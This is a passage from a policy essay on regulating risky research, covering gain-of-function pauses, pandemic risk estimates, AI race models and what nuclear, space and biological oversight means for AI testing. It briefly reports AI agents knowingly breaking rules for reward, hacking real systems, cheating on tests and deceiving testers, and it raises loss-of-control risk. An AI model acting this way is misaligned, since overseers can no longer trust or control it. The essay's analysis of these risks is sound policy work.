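A federal advisory board first recommended publishing the two papers without some details, but in early 2012 it voted to publish both in full (Undark, *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024). Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, accepted that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, but remembers asking himself, "what if something bad does happen?"

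In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium, but it lasted a year. It began after the scientists had made the viruses, so it could prevent only further experiments. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that new American rules followed in February 2013.

### Twenty-one projects stopped, three reviewed

In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and news broke that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made it harder to claim that the best laboratories did not make mistakes.

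In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, the NIH director, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. To test MERS treatments, for example, researchers needed an animal that could catch the disease, and adapting the virus to mice counted as gain-of-function research.

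NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, continue its work. The researchers had to stop and tell NIH immediately if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent. In 2021 NIH concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The government suspended the group's grants in 2024. Democrats on the House committee that investigated the group said they had found no evidence that its research started the COVID-19 pandemic. But NIH had relied on the researchers to report on themselves, and it took years to notice that something was wrong.

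The pause ended in December 2017, when a committee at the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. NIH staff decided what to send to it, and the rules exempted work on vaccines and surveillance, so most pathogen research never reached it. The department kept the committee members' names secret.

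In a fourth case, a team applied in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, using a weakened strain. NIH's scientific reviewers liked the proposal but sent it to the committee, which had no template for the documents it wanted. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

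In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the rules for gain-of-function research with those for "dual-use" research, meaning work that others could misuse. More studies would need special review, though fewer than in an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long pushed for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get details of risky projects. The administration encouraged, but did not require, universities to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

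The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace it. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a biologist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

NIH meanwhile had to decide which research was dangerous without a finished definition. It suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation. A senior NIH official flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

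The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

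A proposal that might cross the line has to go through several checks:

1. The researcher states in writing whether the work meets the definition, and the university certifies the statement.
2. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five people assess the risks and benefits and change the experiment to avoid the banned outcomes.
3. A single independent federal board reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that deny any danger.

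Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. No public funder imposes a penalty nearly this severe on AI researchers.

The policy's wording leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a tuberculosis team breeds bacteria that resist a new drug, to find out which patients the drug would fail. The experiment produces a banned outcome, but funding it is illegal only if the result could do serious harm to society. Reviewers may disagree about that, since resistant tuberculosis already circulates. Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should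 invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

These limits mostly do not apply to computer work. A team may use federal money to design new "forms of biological agents" with software unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern, but the policy covers any plan to make what the team designs. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. There is a good reason to treat software design more leniently than laboratory work, since a file cannot infect anyone and the same software helps to design vaccines. However, someone can steal a copy of the file and pass it to others, who can then order the DNA.

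In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to require screening of DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). From July 2027, NIH will require its grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. Until then, older screening requirements apply. Like the 1976 guidelines, NIH's rule binds only recipients of its funding. The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research does not cover privately funded work either, although officials are considering how to extend it.

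Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects were to stay on hold until the agency had issued instructions and the federal board existed. The board was due by 18 October and the instructions by 17 November, though another passage allows until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the work as paused and showed no instructions from NIH. By then, some tuberculosis projects had been on hold for well over a year.

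### Did the pauses prevent anything?

Pauses and funding rules probably did very little to make recombinant DNA research safer. If the early hazard had been large, accidents should have followed when NIH relaxed the rules, and none did. That evidence covers ordinary cloning in weakened bacteria, so it does not show that the bans on cloning toxin genes or altering the worst pathogens were pointless, because those experiments stayed rare and under review.

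The harm to research was also modest. Scientists lost some months of work and were frustrated, but the first human insulin from bacteria reached patients in 1982, six years after the guidelines. The moratorium may have earned public trust, though nobody can measure that benefit. Without that trust, Congress or more cities could have imposed harsher limits.

Experts' estimates of the danger from gain-of-function research differ by a factor of millions. In 2014 Lipsitch and Alison Galvani used American records of laboratory infections to estimate that a high-containment laboratory has about two infections for every 1,000 years it operates.

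1. Ten laboratories working for ten years add up to 100 laboratory-years. They would have 0.2 infections on average, or an 18% chance of at least one.
2. Lipsitch and another colleague, Thomas Inglesby, put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely at between 5% and 60%.
3. Multiplying 0.2% by that range gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and 0.12% per laboratory.

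Fouchier replied that average records were a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory with special equipment and vaccinated staff, and calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. As with the collider reports, the chance that the calculation is wrong is much larger than the risk it estimates.

The 2014 pause stopped 11 projects for a little over three years, or about 35 project-years. If all of them were as dangerous as Lipsitch feared, the pause avoided a 0.35% to 4% chance of a pandemic. With seven million deaths, roughly the confirmed toll of COVID-19, even the lower figure means about 25,000 deaths avoided on average. By Fouchier's estimate, the pause avoided a one-in-a-billion chance, or less than a hundredth of a death on average. Both estimates imply at least a 96% chance that no pandemic would have started without the pause, so we can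 learn almost nothing about who was right from the absence of a pandemic from these laboratories. If the same experiments later resume unchanged, a pause also only postpones the risk.

The losses are easier to see. The 2014 pause and the nervousness around it also held up low-risk studies. The virologist Christopher Brooke had a grant on hold for months over a strain he considered low-risk. Another virologist, Seema Lakdawala, told Undark that police confiscated weakened viruses from her after biosafety officers misjudged them. She now avoids experiments that could cause such trouble. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so if the current suspensions delay a better drug even slightly, many more people could die.

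Scientists also disagree about how much knowledge the riskiest experiments produce. Kawaoka argues that his flu work showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Lipsitch notes that one mutation crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory but later helped a related strain spread around the world, so results from one strain can mislead people about another.

Known laboratory outbreaks suggest that the rules have often targeted the wrong risks. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work and infected others, and one person died. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Both viruses were natural, so a ban on enhancing pathogens would not have stopped either outbreak. The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, and the pandemic is little evidence about the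 rules on American grants if the virus came from animals. If it came from a laboratory, those rules failed to prevent an accident that killed millions of people.

For nearly 50 years the NIH guidelines have covered organisms with recombinant or synthetic DNA, but not natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed in August to cover all biohazards in the research the agency supports and to remove paperwork for low-risk work. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), universities would have to report every incident at the two highest levels of containment, including possible exposures. Those reports would give officials a much better estimate of how often containment fails than the two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years that Lipsitch and his critics have argued over since 2014. NIH stopped taking comments in October and has not yet decided whether to adopt the draft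 policy.

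## Why do governments so often choose speed, and when are they right to?

In nuclear power and spaceflight, officials repeatedly heard warnings and carried on. They may have feared that a rival state would get ahead, or relied too much on experts who wanted the work to continue. The benefits may also have come before an election and the harms after it, or the danger may have seemed unreal until an accident happened. Each explanation fits only some cases.

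### When the rival drops out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Work continued at full speed, and the first test followed less than eight months later, which suggests that rivalry with Germany was not the only reason for haste.

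Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote about 40 years later, lists the reasons others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure could not start a debate.

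Rotblat also recalled General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If his account is accurate, rivalry did keep the project going, but the rival was the Soviet Union rather than Germany. The rivalry explanation is hard to disprove if any enemy can count as the rival. The war with Japan was also a reason to continue, and it had nothing to do with a race, so rivalry explains the project's start better than its continuation.

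### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over this before he became president, saying "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union" (quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*). Air Force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet missiles, while CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen. There were actually four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

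Better photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually corrected the estimates, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies sharply reduced their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large force.

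The fear of a missile gap was understandable at first. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis mainly to the surge in Soviet missile and space flights that began in 1957, and Soviet leaders encouraged the exaggeration. But as with the bomb, the programme continued after the argument that had won it support no longer held. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the gap did not exist, though officials had other reasons for wanting them, such as making sure that enough would survive a Soviet attack.

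### How a race lowers safety

A race can lead careful people to take risks that none of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

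A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, which is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.

1. Two teams start with complete safety. If one of them cuts s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 2, so it gains 0.005 on average.
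2. That team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster. This costs it 0.005, which cancels the gain, so both teams stay completely safe.
3. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time. The extra danger now costs 0.002, but the gain is still 0.005. All five keep cutting safety until the gain is no larger than the cost, which happens when s is 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

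More rivals raise the risk here because a team that expects to lose has little to lose by being reckless.

Knowing the rival's strength can also raise the risk. Suppose two teams know their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team would give up every precaution to win, which would give it a score of 1.2. The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no more than 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.6, the leader could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.9, and the chance would be 10%. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

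| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's strength lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, so diplomacy can help even if neither team leaves the race.

The finding about knowledge is less secure. In a later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), learning about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and drop their precautions. On balance, open information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a delay in seeing what a rival is doing can keep a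 race going forever. The missile gap also suggests that ignorance can be dangerous. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know the range of possible capabilities and calculate correctly, whereas American politicians, lacking knowledge, adopted the highest available estimate.

There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe steps raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Players took more risks after their opponent did, and tended to take more when they were behind. These results came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the researchers' preregistered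 hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the game is weak evidence of how a minister would treat a danger to everyone.

### Experts with something to sell

Officials can rarely judge a new technology themselves, and the people who understand it best usually want to build it. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest forecasts of Soviet strength. Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers", according to a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

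AI companies have a similar interest in stressing the threat from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money in 2017. He warned American spy agencies that OpenAI would have to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Kratsios, now the president's science adviser, used to be a managing director there.

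The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that doesn't prove the lobbying worked. Transformer also has a stake in the debate. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported research groups and a fellowship programme that were influential under President Biden, when the government restricted chip sales to China.

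The government also depends on these companies for equipment. In October 2026, firms including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into a consortium for the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). This saves public money, but officials who rely on a company's gifts may find it harder to judge its products.

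Still, experts have often been the ones urging caution. In 1974, biologists called for a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Outside advisers doubted that the Fermi 1 reactor was safe, and engineers recommended against launching Challenger, but the people in charge overrode them in both cases. Dependence on experts can explain why officials miss a danger, but not why they ignore experts' warnings.

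### The next election

Voters give politicians little reason to prevent disasters. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who prevented an AI catastrophe would find it even harder to claim credit, since nobody could be sure that it would otherwise have happened.

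Elections can't be the main cause of haste. The Soviet Union had no competitive elections and took greater risks at Mayak and Chernobyl than the United States did with its power plants. Voters could not reward anyone for the Manhattan Project while it was secret. Kennedy's deadline for the Moon landing fell after any second term would have ended. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes a ten-year goal for the Genesis Mission, which also lies beyond Trump's term.

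The political benefit may come from the announcement rather than the result. Kennedy gained from promising the Moon years before anyone reached it, and a president can announce $5 billion for science in an afternoon. If so, long-term safety programmes could also compete for attention, but preventing a catastrophe is a much harder goal to promise than a Moon landing.

### After the accident

Accidents have changed policy more reliably than warnings have. The Challenger accident led to a long pause in launches, Three Mile Island led to a long pause in reactor licences, and both led to closer safety oversight. But governments have also acted without an accident. They prepared for lunar microbes that nobody had ever seen, and NIH wrote its rules on recombinant DNA before any known outbreak. In both cases, respected scientists asked for precautions that would not stop the main programme.

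In August 2026, OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR each published a report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI reported a separate security incident that summer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites all three reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

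The American government did react, with the September safety accord and the October task force. These came faster than most of the older responses but were much weaker, because the accord is voluntary and did not halt any research. Four days after Trump announced the task force, the Energy Department added 18 projects to the Genesis Mission, for a total of 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

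The incidents may not have caused even this response, since critics inside and outside the companies were issuing public warnings at the same time. The incidents were also much less visible than the accident at Three Mile Island. The White House had already acted in June, before the incidents, because of what new models could do, so officials were not simply waiting for an accident.

Companies may hesitate to report dangers because a warning can also reveal their progress to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this problem and finds that laboratories with a valuable lead hide true findings more often. In the model, voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident, and a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up, provided it rewards laboratories as much as a public warning would. The task force's planned early-warning system for AI labs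 could work this way if officials keep the reports secret from competitors.

### The case for going fast

Defenders of speed argue that if careful people stop, less careful people will win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this up to a point. The team with a lead of 0.9 could be far safer than the team with a lead of 0.3 and still win.

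But the leader has to get ahead through ability, not by cutting precautions, and must then be willing to give up some of its lead to take them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, and add that China might attack before an American lead became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI systems rapidly built better successors, the winner's advantage over other countries would grow, but so would the chance that no human controlled the result.

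A second argument for speed is that people learn safety by building things. Nobody could have discovered the xenon problem at Hanford, or the fault in the Artemis I heat shield, from drawings alone. Likewise, researchers can't study how an advanced AI deceives its testers until they have one capable of it. This is a good reason to build in stages and test at each one, but it does little to justify skipping the tests, and it applies only while failures are small enough to survive.

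The third argument is that delay causes deaths, and the best evidence for it comes from nuclear power. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900 deaths. They assumed that fossil fuels, 95% of them coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity, and they used European estimates of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour from coal and 3 from gas. If they had assumed only gas, their estimate of deaths prevented would have been about 90% lower.

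The same figures give a rough price for delaying one large reactor by a year.

1. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.
2. If it replaces coal, it prevents about 230 deaths. If it replaces gas, it prevents about 22.
3. Rasmussen put the yearly chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000. Suppose every meltdown killed 45,000 people, as in the worst case of Brookhaven's 1965 draft. The average would be about 2.3 deaths a year.

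On these numbers, delaying a reactor for a year and burning coal instead would cause far more deaths than would be expected from reactor accidents, even if Rasmussen's estimate of the accident risk was ten times too low. With gas instead of coal, and the accident risk ten times higher, the expected deaths would be about equal. Cleaner modern coal plants would also narrow the gap. Delay could still be worthwhile if it made the reactor safer for decades or avoided contaminating a large area.

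Germany shut eight of its 17 working nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used records of power plants' output to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

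These studies show that excessive caution can kill people, but they don't measure how many deaths American safety rules caused. That would require knowing how many more reactors utilities would have built under looser rules. The case for speed in AI is even less certain, because AI's medical benefits are mostly forecasts and its worst accident could be far larger than a meltdown.

### Is there an AI race to win?

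American officials openly use rivalry to justify AI research. In the order that launched the Genesis Mission, the White House described "a race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), it promised that the mission would help America "win and stay ahead in the AI race". A year earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a similar project to acquire AGI.

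Chinese officials also appeal to competition. Their 2017 development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of leading the world by 2030. Xi also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software at the April 2025 meeting where he warned of unprecedented risks. These goals can justify a great deal of public spending, but they are different from trying to reach superintelligence first.

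American AI companies face real competition from China, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a model close to the best American ones, and its chief executive wants to build AGI. However, according to Transformer, China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. The Wire China also concludes that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI.

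Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on citations of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the two sources are not independent. Published plans also would not reveal a secret programme. The Soviet Union, for example, hid tens of thousands of biological weapons workers for years.

American policy doesn't fit a race to AGI very well either. The government has loosened some limits on selling advanced chips to China, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world use American technology. A country competing for customers might lose some sales if it spent an extra month on testing, but the delay would risk lasting defeat only if the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate all the others.

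Whether a government should race also depends on how bad losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, and assumes that racing is 85% safe. Suppose W is 0.2, a disaster counts as 0, and two equally matched countries choose between racing and stopping. For simplicity, suppose also that a country racing alone is sure to win.

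| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country stops | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Country races | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Each country does best to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. A government in this position is right to want speed only while it has good reason to think its rival won't stop, and it should be willing to give up a lot to get inspections that could show otherwise. If W is above 0.3, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a leader who thinks losing to China would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will race even against a country that has stopped.

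On present evidence, competition with China is a fair reason to fund AI research but a poor reason to neglect testing. The president's request for CAISI is about half of 1% of the $5 billion pledged to the Genesis Mission, so granting it would hardly slow anything down. Holding back a finished model for several months could cause a longer delay, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how close China is. Kennedy's advisers could eventually answer such a question by counting launchers in photographs. AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and much of what officials hear about China's progress comes from companies that want to sell them AI.

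## How far do the lessons of nuclear, space and biological research apply to AI?

Officials in charge of AI face much the same pressures as those who ran the older nuclear, space and biological programmes. Those programmes' safeguards are harder to apply to AI, because most of them worked only where the state owned the dangerous material or paid for the research.

| | Nuclear technology | Crewed spaceflight | Biological research | Advanced AI |
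| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The state for weapons; utilities for American power plants | The state | The state for most academic work; companies for much of the rest | Mostly companies |
| Who holds the expertise? | Government laboratories and their contractors | NASA and its contractors | Universities, government laboratories and companies | Mostly a few companies |
| Can anyone calculate the hazard beforehand? | Fairly well for known reactions and faults | Roughly, from the failure rates of parts | Poorly: estimates for altered flu differ by a factor of millions | Not for loss of control; tests give some idea of misuse risk |
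| Do accidents stay local? | Usually, but fallout can cross borders | Almost always | Not if the organism spreads between people | Not if a model copies itself or a thief shares it |
| How easily can others copy the work? | With difficulty, because they need uranium or plutonium | With great difficulty | Fairly easily, given a skilled team | Training a leading model is hard; copying a finished one is easy |
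| Can outsiders check a rival's restraint? | Often, by watching missiles, reactors and tests | Yes, launches are visible | Barely | Partly for large training runs; barely for software |

### Where AI differs most

In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of the technical information needed to use it (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The AEC could stop a reactor by withholding its fuel. No Western government has comparable control over AI. In March 2026 Britain announced a public laboratory for fundamental AI research, with up to £40 million over six years and computing time worth tens of millions more. The UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* put private investment in British AI since the government took office at over £100 billion, more than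 2,500 times the £40 million.

Raia Hadsell, who chairs the panel that will assess applications to the laboratory, is a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. She is obviously qualified, but officials who want an expert on the most advanced AI often have to choose someone employed by a company that sells it.

The hazard from AI is also much harder to calculate. Konopinski and colleagues could exaggerate the energy from burning nitrogen and still show that the air would cool, because they understood the physics. Rasmussen could estimate the chance of a reactor accident by multiplying the failure rates of pipes and pumps. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI system will try to do. Vermeer noted in 2024 that catastrophe scenarios for AI lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. That criticism is still fair for loss of control, but less so for cyberattacks,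 now that AI agents have broken into real systems.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Baker argues that verifying a rival's compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying compliance with nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips.

Arithmetic supports Baker on large training runs. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in three months would take about 3,200 chips, which an inspector could find and count. But a trained model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also covers, point out that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear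 parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

Training a leading model resembles nuclear work because both need scarce materials and large buildings. But a finished model is more like a virus stored in a laboratory, because a thief could take either one and make more copies of it.

### Are the comparisons any use?

Vermeer, writing for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption, and concludes that none is a suitable model for every kind of AI. International rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, while genetic engineering is a better model for AI that is dangerous but cheap. Encryption is mainly a warning, since the US government tried to restrict the spread of encryption software and failed, partly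 because free-speech protections made the controls legally doubtful. It could face the same problem with AI models that anyone can download.

Vermeer's comparison describes genetic engineering at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference as having no dual use, meaning that it had civilian but no military uses. This is questionable, because Soviet leaders had already set up Biopreparat, partly to make weapons using genetic engineering. If the most reassuring precedent had a hidden military side, agreement among well-meaning researchers offers less protection than it seems to.

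Hatz lists several critics of the nuclear comparison. Some, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Others stress that private companies lead AI research, that software is hard to detect, and that experts still disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, show what won't work, and make people willing to consider bold proposals.

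That defence is reasonable, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to discredit, because every mismatch counts as another lesson. Hatz's sample also over-represents people who find the comparison helpful, since it includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

Other researchers are more cautious about taking designs from the past. The RAND conference proceedings *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) pair hindsight with foresight. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against "ahistorical juxtapositions" and notes that states adopted the controls on nuclear weapons they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. An AI treaty designed around perfect inspection would probably end up weaker than planned for the same reason.

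### Review before the experiment

The closest AI equivalent to the collider reports is testing before release. CAISI has agreements to test Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI models before deployment, according to NIST. The White House's June 2026 order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Both schemes are voluntary. They also come late compared with the collider reviews, since Brookhaven's reviewers reported before the collider ran. By the time the government tests a model, the model exists, someone could steal it, and the company may already be using it internally.

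Public funders could start earlier with their own projects. Before a large training run on a public supercomputer, a team could write down which dangerous abilities might appear, when it will test for them, and what results would stop the run. In another work that Hatz reviews, Wasil and colleagues propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a limit agreed in advance. This is ordinary practice in nuclear safety. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as should have happened the night before the Challenger launch.

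Such a rule would miss most of the leading systems, which companies train on their own machines. To cover those systems, legislators would have to write the rule into law, or agencies would have to require the same evidence from any company that wants to sell them AI.

### CAISI's two jobs

CAISI is supposed to both test and promote American AI. The government recently renamed it, and its mission page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its staff lead unclassified tests of AI that might threaten national security. They also represent the country abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and work to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce had already given the centre both jobs when it created CAISI.

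CAISI's conflict of interest is a milder form of the one created by the AEC's dual mandate. The AEC issued licences, so its wish to see reactors built could lead it to let a dangerous one operate. CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, so its conflict is more likely to affect which tests it runs and which results it publishes. If its staff found that an American model could help a novice make a pathogen, publishing the result would weaken the case against regulation that they are supposed to make to foreign governments.

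The mission page also directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, and it is hard to demonstrate before it happens. (The centre has, however, published research on cheating in tests of AI agents, which is a related problem.)

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd defended openness about the tests by appealing to the promotional job, so the two jobs don't always conflict.

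Officials may not support openness equally for every model. CAISI's website includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's report. That would fit with officials finding comparisons with China easier to publish than bad news about American models, but one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

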